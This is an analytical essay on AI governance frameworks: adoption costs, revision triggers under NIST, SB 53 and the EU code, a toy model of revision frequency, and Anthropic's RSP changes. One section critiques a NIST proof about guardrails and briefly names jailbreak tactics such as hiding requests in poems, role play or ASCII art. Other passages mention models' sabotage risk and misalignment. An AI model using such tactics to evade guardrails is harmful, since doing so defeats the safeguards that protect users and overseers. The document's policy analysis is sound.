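A company that delays adopting a framework usually uses AI anyway. If the retailer waits three years for a standard test of hiring tools, its tool will rank applicants throughout that time. This is a good reason for a company to adopt at least part of a framework now, unless it is willing to stop using the tool.

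Supporters of early adoption also point out that nobody can collect the missing records later. That is true, but the benefit depends on what the company records. If the retailer keeps the tool's rankings, its version number and every case in which a recruiter overruled it, a future analyst can apply a better test to the old data, which a completed checklist alone would not allow.

Colorado has repealed the act that gave the AI RMF its most prominent legal role, and in Texas a company can get the same protection by testing as by following the framework. Avoiding penalties is therefore now only a modest reason to adopt a framework in these two states, although customers may still require one by contract.

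The most concrete argument for waiting is cost. Suppose full adoption costs the retailer $60,000 a year and a serious incident would cost it $1 million. Adoption pays for itself only if it lowers the yearly chance of such an incident by at least 6 percentage points. If the chance is already only 4 percent, even a perfect framework would cost more than it saved. An inventory and a list of owners might cost $5,000, and would pay for themselves if they lowered the chance by half a percentage point. This calculation leaves out the losses of applicants whom a biased tool rejects, because those losses don't appear in the retailer's accounts.

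Critics such as Enríquez worry about false confidence, because a manager who sees every box ticked may approve a system she would otherwise have questioned. This is plausible, but no one knows how often it happens. The retailer can reduce the danger by allowing "unknown" as an answer on its forms and requiring a manager to sign for every system with an "unknown" answer.

Changing rules are another reason for caution. Colorado's first act would have required annual impact assessments, but the requirement never took effect. A company that had prepared them could still use its inventory of AI tools, because under the new law it has to know which tools influence decisions about people.

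The retailer should make the inventory, name the owners and start keeping detailed records now, since none of this depends on better measures. It should run the tests it can afford and treat the scores as provisional. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is less urgent. Unless a customer insists on one, the retailer would probably do better to spend the money on checking a few hundred of the tool's rankings by hand.

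## How frameworks are revised, and whether frequent revision helps

NIST is already rewriting the AI RMF, so if the furniture retailer adopts it this winter, its managers will want to know when the next version is coming and how much of their work it will undo. That depends partly on what prompts a revision, which can be a date, an event (such as an accident or a change of government) or new evidence, such as a study showing that a recommended test misses half of the dangerous models.

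### What sets off a revision

In version 1.0 of the AI RMF, NIST promised to review the framework regularly, with a formal review involving outside experts and users by 2028, five years after publication. A major revision changes the first digit of the version number (2.0), and a minor one changes the second (1.1). NIST planned to update the Playbook more often, incorporating comments twice a year. It invited comments at any time and said there would be no "final version".

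Of the AI RMF's triggers for revision, new evidence is the weakest. NIST (2023) writes that technology, international standards and adopters' experience will inform updates, but doesn't say what kind of finding would require one. If a hospital showed NIST that MEASURE 2.6 was unworkable, NIST could still wait until 2028.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a stricter timetable for large developers of the most capable models. They must review their published frameworks at least once a year and update them as appropriate. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Its framework must also describe the criteria that trigger an update, but the developer chooses them.

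New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also calls for a yearly review. The version legislators passed that summer required developers to consider changes in their models' capabilities and in industry practice. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses all three triggers. Providers can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to assess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. Every update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. The company must give the European AI Office the new text within five business days.

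| Rule | Date | Event | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Formal review by 2028 | None specified | A general intention to learn from use |
| SB 53 | Review at least once a year | The developer's own criteria | The developer's own criteria |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Review every year | None specified | Considered at the yearly review |
| EU code of practice | Assessment every 12 months | A serious incident, a near miss or a major change in how the company develops models | Signs that a safeguard is weakening or a model's abilities have changed |

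A fixed review date guarantees that someone will reread the framework, though they may have learned nothing since the last review. A trigger based on evidence is more useful but harder to set up, because someone has to collect the evidence. For example, a hospital could promise to replace its dosing test if pharmacists find that more than 2 percent of the answers the test passes are dangerous, but this works only if pharmacists regularly check a sample of those answers.

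### How often frameworks have changed

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework*, the model for the AI RMF, came out in February 2014. Version 1.1 followed in April 2018 and version 2.0 in February 2024, after gaps of 50 and 70 months. Measurement was a problem for this framework too. A January 2017 draft of version 1.1 had a section on measuring cybersecurity, but after public comment NIST turned it into advice on self-assessment.

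The AI RMF has been at version 1.0 for 46 months, which is not unusually long for a NIST framework. Its first revision began with a White House instruction rather than a measurement finding. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST has since posted a notice that it is revising the framework.

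At least one of the framework's 19 categories, GOVERN 3, is directly affected because it covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. The effect on MEASURE 2.11, which covers fairness and harmful bias, is less clear because it doesn't use the banned phrase. NIST's decision won't change how the retailer's hiring tool treats men and women.

Dickey's *AI by any other name* reports that a second order, issued by President Trump on 29 September 2026, directed federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Existing legal definitions stay the same for now. A day later, NIST's updated and renamed web page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old title. Renaming the framework would leave adopters and lawyers with some references to update and would not reduce any risk.

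AI companies have revised their frameworks faster. OpenAI published a trial version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers that its framework tracks, saying it would handle the problem through other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it said built on its research into how to identify and evaluate manipulation by AI. DeepMind's addition is the clearest case among these companies of measurement research leading to a new provision. But the evidence was probably not strong enough to settle whether frameworks should cover this risk, since the two companies reached opposite conclusions.

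Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last 134 days of that period. Anthropic keeps a public log of the changes and gives reasons for many of them:

| Version | Date | Main change | Part played by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three, and no fixed sixfold buffer | The tests could not support the buffer |
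| 2.1 | March 2025 | A new weapons threshold, and two AI research thresholds in place of one | None stated |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer kinds of insider | None stated |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite | Tests for biological danger had been inconclusive |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer definition of doubled AI progress | Readers had found the old definition ambiguous |
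| 3.2 | April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews | None stated |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New threshold for novel weapons | New wording meant to fit the danger better |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower definition of accelerated AI progress | The old definition was hard to apply |

None of these changes followed from a newly validated measure. Two of them, in versions 2.0 and 3.0, were made partly because the company found that measurement was worse than it had hoped. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 made a definition more precise, which is the first step towards a measurement standard but well short of one.

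### Why revise often

Early rules rest on guesses. Anthropic's first policy included placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously, and by 2024 its staff had replaced them with tasks they considered better. Under the old text, they may have needed to amend the policy before making the switch. If a framework names a poor test and nobody can change the framework, staff have to choose between breaking the rule and running the poor test.

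Using a framework also produces evidence that its drafters couldn't have had. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts, so a model could look less capable than it was. Staff began to track these omissions systematically.

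Experience with a framework can also lead a company to loosen a rule. After the three-day delay, Anthropic doubled the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. If time horizons double every four months, a model's horizon grows by a factor of about 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six. The change gave the company more time to test properly, but it also meant that models could improve much more between tests.

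Even a good rule becomes less suitable over time if the technology changes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to describe the safeguards the company would need two capability levels ahead. Since version 3.0 it has covered only the next level, and Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic came to see planning further ahead as "overly rigid". Their analysis appeared on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, and the views are their own.

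#### A toy model of the best interval

The numbers in this model are invented. Each revision costs K, which covers the work of drafters and adopters. A new text is fully up to date, and the monthly cost of using it rises by a for every month of its age. If drafters revise every T months, the average monthly cost is

K/T + aT/2

The first part falls as revisions become rarer and the second part rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

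T = √(2K/a)

With K = 18 and a = 1, the best interval is √36, or six months. If the text goes out of date four times as fast (a = 4), the best interval is √9, or three months.

| Months between revisions | Monthly cost when a = 1 | Monthly cost when a = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5 | 20 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 12 |
| 6 | 6 | 15 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 25.5 |

The best interval between revisions shrinks more slowly than the technology speeds up. In this example, the interval only halves when the technology moves four times as fast. Drafters don't need to find the best interval exactly, because one twice or half as long raises the cost by only 25 percent. A yearly review, as in SB 53, would be tolerable in the slower case but would cost more than twice the minimum in the faster one.

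A larger number of adopters doesn't by itself justify a longer interval between revisions. More people have to study each new version, but more people also suffer from an outdated one, so K and a both rise. The interval should be longer if other documents depend on the text. When NIST revises the AI RMF, people also have to check its profiles, crosswalks and any contracts that cite it. If that work raised K from 18 to 72 and a stayed at 1, the best interval would be a year.

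The model also assumes that every revision brings the text fully up to date, which drafters can't do when nobody knows what the better rule would be. Suppose half of the growing cost comes from problems that a new draft could fix, and the other half arises because the necessary measures don't exist yet. Only the first half affects the best interval, so a falls from 1 to 0.5 and the best interval rises from 6 months to about 8.5. Immature measurement is therefore a reason to revise less often, unless the drafters learn something between versions.

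### NIST's proof about guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced that a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, supported a move from "one and done" security to continuous monitoring and updating. The proof is about guardrails, the rules and filters meant to stop an AI system from acting on forbidden prompts. NIST claims that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.

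The argument in Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. It uses a version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin and goes roughly like this:

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts. If someone names the longest one, an attacker can make a longer one by adding a harmless sentence at the front.
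2. Choose a number n. Only a finite number of computer programs are n bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. Infinitely many forbidden prompts are therefore too complex for any program that short to print.
3. Now write a program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. It stops when it finds a proof that some prompt is too complex in this sense, and prints that prompt.
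4. This program can be very short. It has to store n, but a number as large as a million takes only about 20 bits, and the other instructions have a fixed length. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. It would then be a short program that prints a prompt no short program can print. This is a contradiction, so the search must never succeed. Prompts of this kind exist, but no checker can prove that any particular prompt is one of them.

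Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which limit prompt length. This version assumes the policy has far fewer guardrails than there are possible hostile prompts.

Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will get past any policy, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. The checker cannot prove how complex a prompt is, but a filter can block a prompt without knowing that. The search in step 3 even goes through prompts that, by Vassilev's definition, the policy already blocks. A filter that rejects every prompt is also a counterexample to NIST's claim, because it is a single rule that no hostile prompt can get past. Such a filter would make a chatbot useless, so a proof of the claim would have to include a condition on how many legitimate prompts the system must answer, and Vassilev's proof doesn't.

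The practical evidence is much stronger. Vassilev describes attackers who hide a request in a poem, a role play or a picture made of keyboard characters. He also cites tests in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. Even without a theorem, anyone who relies on a fixed filter should expect attackers to get past it.

Vassilev argues that adding newly discovered attacks to a policy may help, because a prompt that got past the old rules may fail against the new ones, but he doesn't prove that updating works either. NIST advises searching for new attacks before criminals find them, continually updating the guardrails, and planning how to limit the damage and recover quickly when a guardrail fails. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. This is sensible security practice, but it doesn't settle how often to rewrite a risk framework, because a company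 can update its filters every day under a framework that hasn't changed in years. The framework only has to require the updates, assign someone to make them and set a deadline.

### What frequent revision costs

Adopters have to review their records each time a framework is revised. Suppose the retailer follows 25 subcategories of the AI RMF and needs two hours to compare the old and new versions of each and correct its records. A revision then takes 50 hours. If NIST revised the framework every month, the retailer would spend 600 hours a year on this, about a third of one employee's working time, and would probably stop reading the updates.

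If frameworks were revised frequently, people who maintain related documents would also fall behind. NIST took 31 months to replace its first crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, so if it had revised the AI RMF every year, the crosswalk would have been out of date most of the time. NIST planned to update even the Playbook about twice a year, but is now waiting for the framework's revision before updating it.

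Revisions can matter more when a law refers to the framework. The Texas defence for internal reviews refers to the *latest* version of NIST's generative AI profile, so a new profile could change what counts as a defence without a vote in the legislature. Naming a fixed version would have given companies more certainty, but they might eventually have had to follow advice that NIST had abandoned.

Frequent changes also make results hard to compare. In February 2026, Anthropic defined its AI research threshold as the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April it clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities overall, not the productivity of researchers. By July the baseline was the fastest pace that Anthropic had sustained without much help from AI. Each definition may be better than the one before. But readers can't tell how much closer the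 company came to the threshold between February and August just by comparing two risk reports, because the threshold changed too.

The most serious objection to frequent revision is that a company can loosen a rule just before the rule would start to constrain it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy is a small example. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people its stronger security standard had to stop. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic extended the exclusion to sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders generally. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 and put that standard into effect for the first time. Anthropic called the change minor, and the old standard may have been unrealistic, but the new one was easier to meet.

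### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), released on 24 February, was a larger test. In the previous version, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Many readers took this to mean that the company would pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Version 3.0 no longer contains the commitment's wording.

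Williams and Freund compare the old and new texts in detail. These are the main differences:

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied if risks could not be kept acceptable | No longer implied |
| Security against theft by states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI research | Stronger duties once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | One threshold, at doubled AI progress |
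| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Existing protections against biological misuse | In force | Still in force, whatever competitors do |
| Public reporting | Mainly on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some internal models |
| Future safety work | Broad standards for later levels | A public list of specific but non-binding goals |

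#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses to add protections while others carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace. The developer that paused will also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic changed its commitments because it forecast that pausing would put it behind competitors, a situation it concedes "has not yet arisen". The forecast may be right, but any company with a rival can make the same argument against almost any costly safeguard.

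The second argument is that companies have a strong reason to decide that a model hasn't crossed a threshold when admitting that it has could force them to stop work. They may be more honest if the consequences are milder. Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its AI research threshold fits this argument, but METR had published its estimate of roughly doubled progress five days earlier, so Anthropic would have found it hard to say nothing.

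#### What critics objected to

Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe its promise was firmer than it was. The policy had always contained an exception, which in the first version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version broadened it, so that Anthropic could lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In version 3.0, 29 months after the first, the same reasoning became part of the policy's basic structure.

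Williams and Freund worry that other companies will follow. When they wrote, eleven others had published similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's. The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and each company can now cite the others as a reason to do less.

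Critics also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals without waiting for anyone else. They argue that if only regulation can solve the collective problem, the company should be campaigning harder for it.

#### A mixed verdict

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. In their view, the company could keep the promise and actually pause, keep the promise but use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, because relying on the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that each new model added little risk even when it added a lot. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models that the public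 can't use, and a promise to try to match any competitor's stronger safeguards if the cost is similar. They conclude that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

This is a fair assessment of the pause, but its three options don't cover everything that changed. The old policy required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. The case had to identify the main risks from misaligned models and explain how Anthropic had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement.

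Collective action is a poor explanation for this change. Anthropic could have written the affirmative case whatever its competitors did, and doing so would have slowed it far less than a pause. A better defence is that Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models without waiting for the threshold, and that the new risk reports continue this work. But Anthropic previously had to explain how the risks had been reduced to an acceptable level, whereas in a risk report it can state that they haven't been.

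The charge that revision loosens commitments is therefore partly right about Anthropic. The company kept the protections it had already built, but gave up or weakened several that it would soon have had to build or justify. Revising less often would not have prevented this, since version 3.0 came more than nine months after the previous version. Of the four quick updates that followed, one gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews. The frequency of revision matters less than the direction of a change, how close the company is to having to comply with the rule it is changing, and who can object.

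### Making it harder to loosen a rule unnoticed

The easiest remedy is to publish a comparison of the old and new texts. Anthropic lists marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, where readers needed one most. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a marked-up copy would be nearly unreadable. A crosswalk that labels each old commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, moved or dropped would work better. NIST's method for mapping documents already has suitable labels, such as "subset", which would show that a new commitment covers only part of the old one and the company has therefore promised less.

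Companies should also give reasons for their revisions, as SB 53 requires for material changes and the EU code requires for updates. Bad reasons are easier to criticize once they are published, but publishing them doesn't stop the change, and under SB 53 the public may not see them until 30 days after it. Reasons can also be incomplete. Anthropic explained the rewrite at length but, according to Williams and Freund, gave no explanation in the policy for removing radiological and nuclear weapons. A useful justification would include the evidence behind each change and the finding that would reverse it.

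Outside approval is a stronger check, but none of these rules requires it. The European AI Office receives a new framework but doesn't have to approve it. Anthropic's trust is separate from its management, but the company created it. Medical device regulation in the United States is more demanding. The maker of a device that uses AI can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan that describes future changes, how the maker will test them and what risks they could bring. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, but needs permission for significant changes outside the plan.

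A developer safety policy could work in a similar way. An outside body would agree in advance that the company may replace leaked test questions, add a threshold or tighten a safeguard whenever it likes. Raising a threshold or removing a duty would need approval. It would be difficult to find someone to give that approval, because a reviewer of AI thresholds would often have to judge between two unvalidated tests, whereas an FDA reviewer can ask for clinical evidence that a device still works. Approval would also take time, which is a serious problem if the old rule turns out to be dangerous. A company should therefore be able to tighten a rule at once and seek approval afterwards.

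A waiting period for rule changes needs no approving body. Under the 27th Amendment to the US Constitution, a law that changes the pay of members of Congress can't take effect until after the next election to the House of Representatives, so members who vote for a raise may not be in office to receive it. A company could similarly apply a looser rule only to models whose training begins after the change. Anthropic would then have had to meet the earlier insider standard for Claude Opus 4 or say openly that it couldn't.

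When a test changes, the company should run the old and new tests side by side for at least one round, because the extra work is small compared with the confusion it prevents. Suppose a hospital's old chatbot scored 90 percent on last year's dosing test, and its new chatbot scores 80 percent on this year's harder one. Patients might conclude that the advice has got worse. If the hospital also gives the old chatbot this year's test and it scores 75 percent, patients can see that the new one is probably better.

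The same can be done with thresholds. For one reporting period after any change, a company would judge its models by both the old and new wording and publish both results. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report came close to this for novel weapons, and readers could tell that the new wording had made a difference. They could then ask Anthropic to defend the new wording as it applied to a specific model and a specific danger.
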